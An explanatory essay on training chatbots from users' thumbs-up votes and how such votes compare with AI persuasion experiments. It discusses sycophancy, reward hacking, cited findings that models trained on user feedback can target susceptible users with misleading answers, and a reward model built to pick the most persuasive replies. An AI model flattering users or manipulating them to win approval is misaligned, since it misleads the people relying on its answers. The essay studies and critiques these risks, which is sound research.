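# Thumbs-Up Feedback from Chatbot Users as a Training Signal, Compared with Persuasion Experiments

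## How ratings of AI answers become a training signal

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on a huge body of writing. This makes it fluent, but a likely continuation of a text is not always a useful reply to a question, so developers then train the model further on judgements of its replies. Many of these judgements come from annotators, people recruited, usually for pay, to judge AI answers under written instructions. Others are thumbs votes, which users of ChatGPT and similar products can choose to give by tapping the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each answer.

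Developers can train on both kinds of judgement, but the people who vote are not trained to rate answers. They are often rating an answer about their own opinions or lives, and that answer may have changed their minds before they rated it. In these respects, the votes somewhat resemble data from a persuasion experiment, which randomly assigns people to messages or conversations and measures the effect on their attitudes, beliefs or intentions. How much this matters depends on how developers use the ratings.

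### From an annotator's choice to a reward

Suppose a writer pastes a short story into a chatbot and says it is ready to send to publishers. The model replies that the dialogue is strong but the ending repeats the opening, so the story needs another draft (answer A). To collect ratings from annotators, the developer has a model write another reply to the same message, which congratulates the writer and lists some publishers (answer B). An annotator who has never met the writer reads both replies and picks one. Records of such choices are called preference data.

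The historical reference for this procedure is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels. Those hired went through onboarding, worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if they couldn't tell.

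The instructions for the final evaluations asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, the annotator should favour an answer that refutes the premise. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. While labelling the training data, however, the same workforce put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Whether written guidelines guard against pleasing the user therefore depends on what the developer writes in them.

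Some recent rating procedures are more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair of answers independently. They rated their preference on a six-grade scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or rejected both, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could check facts with a search engine but could not use a chatbot. Science annotators needed a relevant degree. If a question rested on a false premise, the guidelines generally favoured the answer that addressed the premise. An annotator judging the short story this way would have to check whether the ending repeats the opening.

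Careful annotators still disagree. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs, with more agreement on law than on the arts. NVIDIA's published agreement is much higher, partly because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely.

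Annotation projects also differ in how much detachment they ask for. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries were paid $28 to $90 an hour to give what the instructions called their "genuine opinions". It is hard to know how typical any of these projects is because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

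Annotators can't judge every reply a model writes during training, so the developer trains a stand-in. This is the reward model, a model that predicts human ratings. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual way to fit it starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

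$$L_{\text{pair}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, and $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected. $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $r_\phi$ is the score from the reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\phi$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training then raises B's score relative to A's. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

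In the next step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is now the reward signal. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a reward model is an approximation and heavy optimisation tends to exploit its errors. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to represent.

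### A vote with nothing beside it

With thumbs feedback, the user reads a single answer in the live chat and may or may not tap a thumb. The pairwise loss needs scores for two answers to the same prompt, and here there is only one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies generally get free feedback in this form, so the standard recipe does not directly apply.

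One remedy is to turn the problem into a yes-or-no prediction. The developer trains a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that an answer, in its conversation, will get a positive vote. The loss for a single example is the binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{vote}} = -\big[\,t\log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The label $t$ is 1 for a positive vote and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is zero for each example. When the classifier predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 if the user votes up and 2.30 if the user votes down. Averaged over many votes, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual rates, and the developer can then use $p$ as a reward signal. The developer decides whether 0 means only a thumbs-down or also covers answers that got no reaction, as in the system Meta built on heart reactions.

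Two answers to one prompt share the same user, topic and history, so whatever these add to both scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A single vote has no second score to subtract. A thumbs-up may be due to the answer, to a good reply three turns earlier, or to the user's cheerful mood, and the classifier has to separate these influences using votes from unrelated conversations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a credit assignment problem in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the paper on Meta's system.

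One experiment tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single rated answers instead of pairs. It used a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, keeping one answer at random from each pair and labelling it 1 if the annotator had accepted it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. This is good evidence that a model can learn to rank answers from single labels. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up votes, because every label came from an annotator who had seen both answers, while a user voting in a live chat has seen only one.

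Another remedy does without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adjust the chatbot model directly on separate good and bad examples. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes people as valuing outcomes by comparison with a reference point, and as feeling losses more keenly than equal gains. The method begins by measuring how far training has changed the probability of an answer:

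$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same thing for a frozen copy of the starting model. A positive $r_\theta$ therefore means that the answer has become more likely. Each example then has a value,

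$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is a good example}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is a bad example}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting copy, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. So the loss falls when an answer with a thumbs-up gains probability beyond the general drift, and when an answer with a thumbs-down loses it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer correct for lopsided votes. With ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues would weight each good example 10 to 15 times as heavily.

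The two remedies are closely related. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives KTO for a simple classifier and obtains a variant of logistic regression, whose standard loss is cross-entropy.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs a chosen and a rejected answer for every prompt, and found KTO as good or better on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In the test most similar to thumbs voting, they kept only one answer per prompt for KTO, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO. The margins of error are almost four points either way, so this is closer to a tie than a win, but a tie on so much less data is still impressive. KTO also largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit, which helps if some users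 hit the wrong button. This doesn't help when many users err in the same direction, because KTO then learns the error as part of the pattern.

In practice, votes can be combined with other training signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post about a GPT-4o update it had just withdrawn, describes training with several reward signals at once. These cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

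### The case for votes

NVIDIA needed several qualified people and a written justification for every comparison, while users give thumbs votes for free during ordinary use and continue to do so after each new release. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such binary feedback as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. Williams and colleagues, whose own experiments with simulated users give reason for caution about training on such feedback, add that companies have a commercial interest in user satisfaction and that votes could help tailor answers better to each person.

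Han and colleagues make the more principled argument that annotation optimises for "proxy preferences defined by researchers", when the aim should be to serve the people who use the model. Two other papers give this argument considerable support. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, finds that guidelines and onboarding heavily shape annotators' choices. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their annotators did not write the prompts and could misread what the writers intended. For example, only the person who wrote the message about the short story knows whether they wanted criticism or a list of publishers.

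Votes also come from conversations that annotators may never see. NVIDIA's guidelines required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, but people still bring such questions to chatbots. The wider coverage is useful, though laypeople may struggle to tell a sound answer from a reassuring one on these subjects.

Some evidence suggests that votes reflect more than a passing mood. Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta's chatbot whose first-day thumbs-up rate was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-down rate went with 7% lower odds. This is a correlation, and people return to products for many reasons besides being well served. OpenAI defends the signal more modestly, as "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That seems right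 for broken code or a misread request, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret when the answer is one the user wanted to hear.

### What counts as sycophancy

The worry is that such answers are sycophantic, meaning that they endorse a user's claim, preference or self-assessment when the case calls for correction or doubt. Answer B is sycophantic if the short story's ending needs rewriting, but not if the story really is ready for publishers, because then the answer is correct.

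*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this distinction. Its automated grader first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of personal experience, and only then assesses whether the answer should have challenged it. Strongly disputing a valid claim counts as a separate mistake. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

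An answer can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test with three conditions: the user gives a cue about what they believe or want, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer a worse guide to the truth, for instance by leaving out a needed caveat. Warmth, politeness and appropriate empathy do not meet the test by themselves, but a reply that accurately praised the story's dialogue and didn't mention its ending could meet it.

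Some researchers define sycophancy more narrowly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is factually wrong and the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, and it treats flattering praise as a different behaviour. This definition allows clean experiments on factual questions, but it leaves out much of what people ask chatbots to judge, such as a story, a quarrel with a friend or a plan to change jobs. To show that people prefer sycophantic answers under any of these definitions, researchers have to count how often people vote for answers that agree with them and also check how often those people were right.

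## What persuasion experiments measure, and how far thumbs votes resemble them

Even with both of those counts, a vote wouldn't show whether the reply changed the user's mind. The writer who taps thumbs-up under a congratulatory reply may have been sure of the short story all along, or may have had doubts that the reply removed. We can't tell which from the vote, because nobody asked the writer beforehand. Persuasion experiments are designed to distinguish these cases, and researchers have now run many of them with chatbots.

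### How an experiment isolates persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies that together were the largest investigation of AI persuasion when they appeared in *Science*. The team recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The studies had 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and the team put the number of different people at 42,357.

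Each participant passed a short writing test and then received one political issue at random. To provide a baseline, they answered three questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box before seeing anything from a chatbot.

The researchers then assigned participants to groups at random. People in the treatment group talked to one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them of a fixed stance using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting many facts. Others read a 200-word message written by an AI, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could last two to ten turns. Participants earned their fixed fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again, and the researchers told them what the study had been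 about.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings at the end. A regression that also takes account of the starting point gives a more precise estimate:

$$Y_i^{\text{after}} = \alpha + \tau\,T_i + \beta\,Y_i^{\text{before}} + \varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is the rating of participant $i$, and $T_i$ is 1 for participants who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for those in the control group. $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how strongly the earlier rating predicts the later one, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the equation doesn't explain. $\tau$ is the effect of the conversation. If people with the same earlier rating end at 60 with the conversation and at 50 without it, $\tau$ is 10 percentage points.

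Persuasion experiments include a control group because ratings can change for reasons other than persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people rated a policy on similar scales, and their average rose from 50 before the treatment to 61 after it. Part of a rise like that could come from answering the same questions twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to see. If people are randomly assigned to the persuasive conversation or the control group, these influences affect both groups, and comparing the groups cancels them out. Some researchers also have the control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so that both groups have talked to one.

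A conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and one with GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5. The written messages moved people by six to seven points, and conversations with the same models moved them about three points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured effects of about 14 points with newer models, well above what champion debaters achieved. When they contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A user who votes right after reading an answer does so when its influence is near its peak.

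In the 2025 studies, the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and instructions to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The same instructions reduced the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the two versions differed only in the training that follows the first phase of learning from text. OpenAI does not disclose enough about that training for outsiders to tell whether user votes contributed to the change.

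### A reward model for changing minds

Hackenburg and colleagues also built something close to a system trained on votes. They took 56,283 conversations from their earlier experiments, each with a record of how the participant's opinion had changed, and trained GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation so far. The result is a reward model whose label is a shift in attitude, where a chatbot developer would use an annotator's choice or a thumbs-up. In new conversations, a chatbot model wrote $k$ candidate replies at each turn, at least 12 in one study and 20 in another. The participant saw only the one with the highest score:

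$$y^{*} = \underset{y\,\in\,\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}}{\arg\max}\; r_\phi(h,y)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation up to that point and $r_\phi(h,y)$ is the persuasion that the reward model predicts from reply $y$. Unlike reinforcement learning, the procedure leaves the chatbot model unchanged.

Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta's Llama family by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

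The share of accurate claims by the Llama models fell by 2.2 percentage points, although nothing in the reward favoured false claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause, because when the researchers told the larger Llama model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made them more accurate and had no detectable effect on persuasion. So a developer who trains a model to copy well-received answers may get a different result from one who searches for the highest-scoring answers.

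A developer could use the same procedure to select replies by their predicted chance of getting a thumbs-up. The more often the thumbs-up and persuasion reward models favored the same reply, the more the resulting chatbot would resemble one designed to persuade.

### Votes beside annotation and experiments

Thumbs votes share some features with the annotation that Ouyang et al. and Wang et al. organised, and others with the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg et al.

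| | Annotation | Thumbs voting | Persuasion experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Screening and onboarding | None | A writing test, but no training in judging answers |
| Instructions | Detailed written criteria | Usually none on what a vote should mean | How to take part, with no criteria for a good opinion |
| Pay | Usually paid | Unpaid | Fixed fee |
| Incentive to be accurate | Screening and comparison with other annotators | Only the user's own interest in a sound answer | None, since there is no correct rating |
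| Who chose the topic | Whoever wrote the prompt | The user | The researchers, by random draw |
| Number of turns | The annotator reads an exchange from outside | Any number, with the user taking part | Two to ten, with the participant taking part |
| Stake in the answer | Usually none | Often personal | A political opinion, but rarely a decision to make |
| Does the model have information about the person judging? | No | Yes, from the conversation | Yes, from the conversation and sometimes a profile |
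| What the data record | A choice or ranking, sometimes with reasons | A positive or negative mark on one answer | Opinions before and after, plus ratings of the conversation |

Like participants in an experiment, voters have no criteria to apply and have just talked with the thing they are judging. They have more at stake than either participants or annotators, which could make them more careful or more eager to hear good news. Votes most resemble annotation in the final row, because a thumbs-up rates an answer and doesn't directly measure the user's opinion on the topic.

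The row about information needs careful reading, because information about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. In some conditions the models received the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and in others they also received details such as age, education and party. This added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Information matters more for agreement, because a chatbot can argue for a wealth tax without knowing what the user thinks of one, but it can't reliably side with the user without knowing. The writer who says a story is ready for publishers has told the chatbot all it needs to write a flattering reply.

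### The argument in five premises

The case for treating votes as something like persuasion data runs as follows.

1. Voters are untrained and uninstructed, and they choose for themselves whether to vote.
2. They vote inside a conversation that shows the model who they are and what they think.
3. Enough of the rated conversations concern matters with no checkable answer.
4. In those conversations, answers that endorse or shift the user's view earn votes whether or not they are right.
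5. Training on votes produces more of whatever earns them.

Therefore votes mix influence on the user with the quality of the answer, and training on them raises both.

Users' lack of training would by itself only make their votes noisy. The damage comes from errors that push the votes in the same direction, and self-selection could cause these if, say, people who have just had good news are more likely to vote than people who have just had useful criticism.

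Checkable answers protect against the problem, because a user can run a piece of code before voting on it. Users have no comparable way to test whether their story is good or their sister was in the wrong. It is hard to say in advance how many such conversations would be enough to cause the problem, since a model may learn to behave differently only where flattery wins positive votes. Williams and colleagues, for instance, found in simulations that a model can single out a small minority of users whom it can get to vote positively by harmful or misleading means.

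The argument depends mainly on the claim that answers that agree with users or persuade them earn votes regardless of merit. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. People like having their views confirmed, they vote before any bad consequences appear, and they often cannot see what the chatbot did or left out.

Persuasion experiments also provide some indirect evidence, because many of them ask participants to rate the conversation as well as the issue. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

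*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. In combinations where participants felt they had learned more on average, their attitudes also moved more, with a correlation of 0.87. If users give a thumbs-up when they feel they have learned something, a reward model trained on their votes could favour much the same replies as one trained on attitude change.

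Ratings do not always follow influence, however. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose a book, some of them with a chatbot that tried to steer the choice. Their confidence that the book suited them was high in every condition and did not differ significantly between conditions, so a developer watching only such ratings would have had no warning of the steering. These ratings also differ from thumbs votes because the researchers questioned every participant, whereas chatbot users vote only on impulse or when something stands out.

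The premise about training is the safest of the five because it describes what reinforcement learning does. How much it matters depends on how heavily the developer weights votes relative to other reward signals.

A simple formula helps to show what the conclusion amounts to. Suppose the chance of a thumbs-up is

$$\Pr(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma(a\,q + b\,s + c)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $s$ is how far it endorses or shifts the user's view, $c$ stands for everything else, such as the user's mood, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. If $b$ is zero, votes are a noisy measure of quality. If $b$ is positive, a reward model that fits the votes well will score answers by $a\,q + b\,s$.

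With invented weights of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a critical reply to the short story with quality 2 and endorsement −1 scores 1.5, while a congratulatory reply with quality 1 and endorsement 2 scores 2. Training then favours the congratulatory reply, although it is the worse answer. The argument's conclusion therefore needs amending, because training on votes raises influence and quality together only while the two do not compete. When they compete, training can lower quality by up to $b/a$ units for each unit of influence gained. Votes alone don't reveal that ratio, because good answers are often convincing too, so somebody has to judge quality separately.

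### Where the likeness fails

Persuasion experiments randomly assign who has a conversation, so researchers can attribute a change of mind to it. Chatbot users don't receive answers at random. Someone who asks a leading question gets a different reply from someone who asks a neutral one, and may also be the sort of person who votes differently. A developer can avoid this problem with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a live product. But if one version earned more thumbs-up votes, this still wouldn't show that anyone's opinion had changed, because users don't rate their opinion before the conversation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) collects both kinds of data, tracking participants' opinions alongside their satisfaction and trust.

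Ordinary chatbots also have no assigned stance to argue for, but they can still influence people. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which content with no persuasive purpose, such as chatbots' summaries of historical events, shifted users' social and political opinions. The lack of an assigned stance matters more for measurement, because a chatbot that sided with everyone might make supporters of a policy more supportive and opponents more opposed. The average shift could then be zero, and an experiment of the usual design would find no persuasion even though the two groups had moved further apart.

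In some respects experimental participants are more like annotators than users, because researchers pay them and choose their topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much this can matter. They built a working chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After giving everyone a month to get used to the service, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single conversation aimed at changing their view.

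The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Much of the gap arose because the hidden persuasion had few opportunities to occur. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but that share rose only to 60%. Even if the whole effect fell on those 60%, it would be under 0.06 standard deviations, so a passing remark seems to be much weaker than a sustained discussion.

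This is strong evidence against assuming that effects of ten points or more carry over to everyday chatbot use. It is weaker evidence against the argument about votes, because a user who rates an answer about their own story or marriage has already raised the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media. A chatbot with instructions like the hidden ones, but favouring social media, then moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations.

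The most important difference may be whether the chatbot opposes the user's view or supports it. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each user's view. Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs argue for a fixed stance whatever the participant thought, but the people who disagreed at the start could move furthest toward that stance. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 studies, opinion shifted by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed, compared with 15.9 overall. Sycophantic answers support the user's view instead. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which had 1,968 participants, is one of the few experiments to try both opposing and supporting people's views. GPT-4 weakened their existing attitudes but failed to strengthen them.

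Endorsement may therefore earn a thumbs-up without changing the user's opinion. Votes would then reward agreement, and calling them persuasion data would be misleading, though the developer would still be training on something other than quality. But a conversation can affect what people do even when their opinions stay the same. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signatures mainly among those who already did. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a confident writer the story is ready may not change the writer's opinion, but may still lead the writer to send it off too soon.

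### One quantity or several

Results like these suggest that "influence", the word used in the argument's conclusion, may not be a single thing that training could raise or lower. Across the 15 combinations that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (0.05). In a second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was also weak (0.18). Of those eight, packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. The studies had so few conditions that they could have missed a moderate correlation, but their results rule out treating one effect as a stand-in for the other.

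Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, tested whether a wider range of measures reflect a common quantity. They adapted nine published automated tests of persuasiveness and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist seeking a donation, and in a third, it writes misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question. They ranked the models on each test and compared the rankings using Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

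The average $\rho$ across the eight tests that gave stable results was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for measurement noise. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the five frontier models, the average $\rho$ was zero, so the agreement between tests came mainly from small models persuading badly.

Some of the disagreement depends on the kind of persuasion tested. The five tests of open argument agreed moderately with one another, at 0.56, while the three tests of manipulation did not agree with those five or with one another. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this split as suggestive, since eight tests are too few to establish it. Refusals also contributed to the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol got a low score because it corrected the false answer instead of defending it in 64% of its attempts. When it did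 defend the false answer, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% for all the models, so a model that scores low on that test can still be very persuasive.

Seven of the nine tests used another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the person to be persuaded, so the figures do not apply directly to humans. The distinction between ability and willingness is still relevant to votes. Training on votes might leave a model no better at arguing a case but much more willing to tell users they are right. In all nine tests, the model is instructed to persuade, and none measures how readily it agrees with a user unprompted. A developer could run all nine before and after training on votes, find no difference, and miss an important increase in the model's readiness to agree. Anyone testing the argument has to first choose an outcome to measure, whether the writer's vote, the writer's opinion of the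 story or the decision to send it off, and should expect that one may change without the others.

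## Which users vote, and in what kinds of conversation

Votes cover only the answers that users choose to rate, and this self-selection is part of the argument's first premise. The third premise is that enough of the rated conversations concern questions with no checkable answer. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published usage data relevant to these premises, but none has published everything needed to test them.

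### How rarely people vote

Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the messages Meta AI sent received a heart, which seems to be the only published feedback rate for a large chatbot. To leave a heart, a user has to press and hold the message and then pick the emoji. ChatGPT shows its thumbs under every answer, so thumbs votes may be more common, but no major developer appears to have published how often people leave them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) write in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that users often give explicit feedback of any kind in less than a few percent of interactions.

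A popular chatbot would collect many votes even at Meta's rate of one per thousand answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At Meta's rate, that would produce about 2.6 million votes a day, far more than the 100,000 hearts in total that Han and colleagues used to train their reward model. Rare votes are therefore a problem more because voters may differ from other users than because there is too little data.

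The hearts were a heavily skewed sample, concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them as a conversation was ending. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A heart at that point may be thanks for the whole conversation, or just good manners. Users also tended not to react positively when the chatbot refused a request, even if it was right to refuse.

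No developer appears to have published the ages or countries of the users who vote, or whether a small group of enthusiasts casts most of the votes. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages. Young adults would therefore cast nearly half the votes if every age group voted at the same rate per message, but voting rates may differ by age.

### What self-selection does to the votes

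Suppose 2,000 writers get frank criticism of their short stories, another 2,000 get praise, and 70% of each group are satisfied with the answer. In each group, 2% of the dissatisfied writers vote, which gives 12 thumbs-down. Of the satisfied writers, 2% of those who got praise vote, which gives 28 thumbs-up. Only 0.5% of those who got criticism vote, which gives 7, because most go straight back to their drafts. Praise therefore gets 70% thumbs-up (28 of 40 votes) and criticism gets 37% (7 of 19), even though the two groups were equally satisfied.

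In general, if a share $w$ of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at rates $k_+$ and $k_-$, the share of votes that are positive is

$$v = \frac{w\,k_+}{w\,k_+ + (1-w)\,k_-}$$

This equals $w$ only if the two rates are the same or everyone agrees. A difference between the rates that is the same for every answer would distort the average, but better-liked answers would still get a higher share of thumbs-up. The difference damages training when the rates depend on the kind of answer, as they do for the writers.

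Counting silence as a negative label, as Meta did with hearts, doesn't remove the problem. Praise would get a positive reaction from 1.4% of its readers and criticism from 0.35%, so a classifier would learn that praise is four times as likely to succeed.

Developers can't easily correct for this because they see only the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and two numbers aren't enough to determine three unknowns. Morandi and Viswanathan tested a statistical correction on a public dataset with simulated votes. When they supplied rough assumptions about how readily people vote, the main version of their method missed the true quality by 4 to 13 percentage points. Without those assumptions, every version they tried missed by 22 to 33 points. They argue that a developer can get the assumptions from the feedback itself, for instance from how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. But that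 imbalance could mean either that unhappy users vote more or that the answers are bad.

Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users vote more often, and they cite a working system whose quality was 34% by raw feedback but 83% after correction. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to vote between nine and ten times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap.

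Dissatisfied users are very unlikely to be overrepresented ninefold among those who vote on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 and found that 79.8% had a thumbs-up. If dissatisfied users had been nine times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, more than 97% of Claude's users would have had to be satisfied. The bias seems more likely to differ from product to product, so a correction that works for one chatbot may make another's votes more misleading.

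### What people use chatbots for

The best starting point for the third premise is a study by Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 and had a language model sort the messages by topic, so that no person read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

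That figure is too broad to support the premise, since a message can be unrelated to work and still have a factual answer. One of the classifier's examples is a question about whether ice reduces pimples. Relationships and personal reflection, the narrowest relevant category, accounted for only 1.9% of messages, and games and role play accounted for another 0.4%.

The relevant share lies somewhere between these extremes, because people also ask for judgements under other headings. The short-story writer's request would count as writing, which made up about 24% of messages by mid-2025. The most common writing request was to edit or critique text the user had supplied. Practical guidance made up another 29%. It includes health advice, which a layperson may not be able to check, and tutoring, which a user can often check against a textbook.

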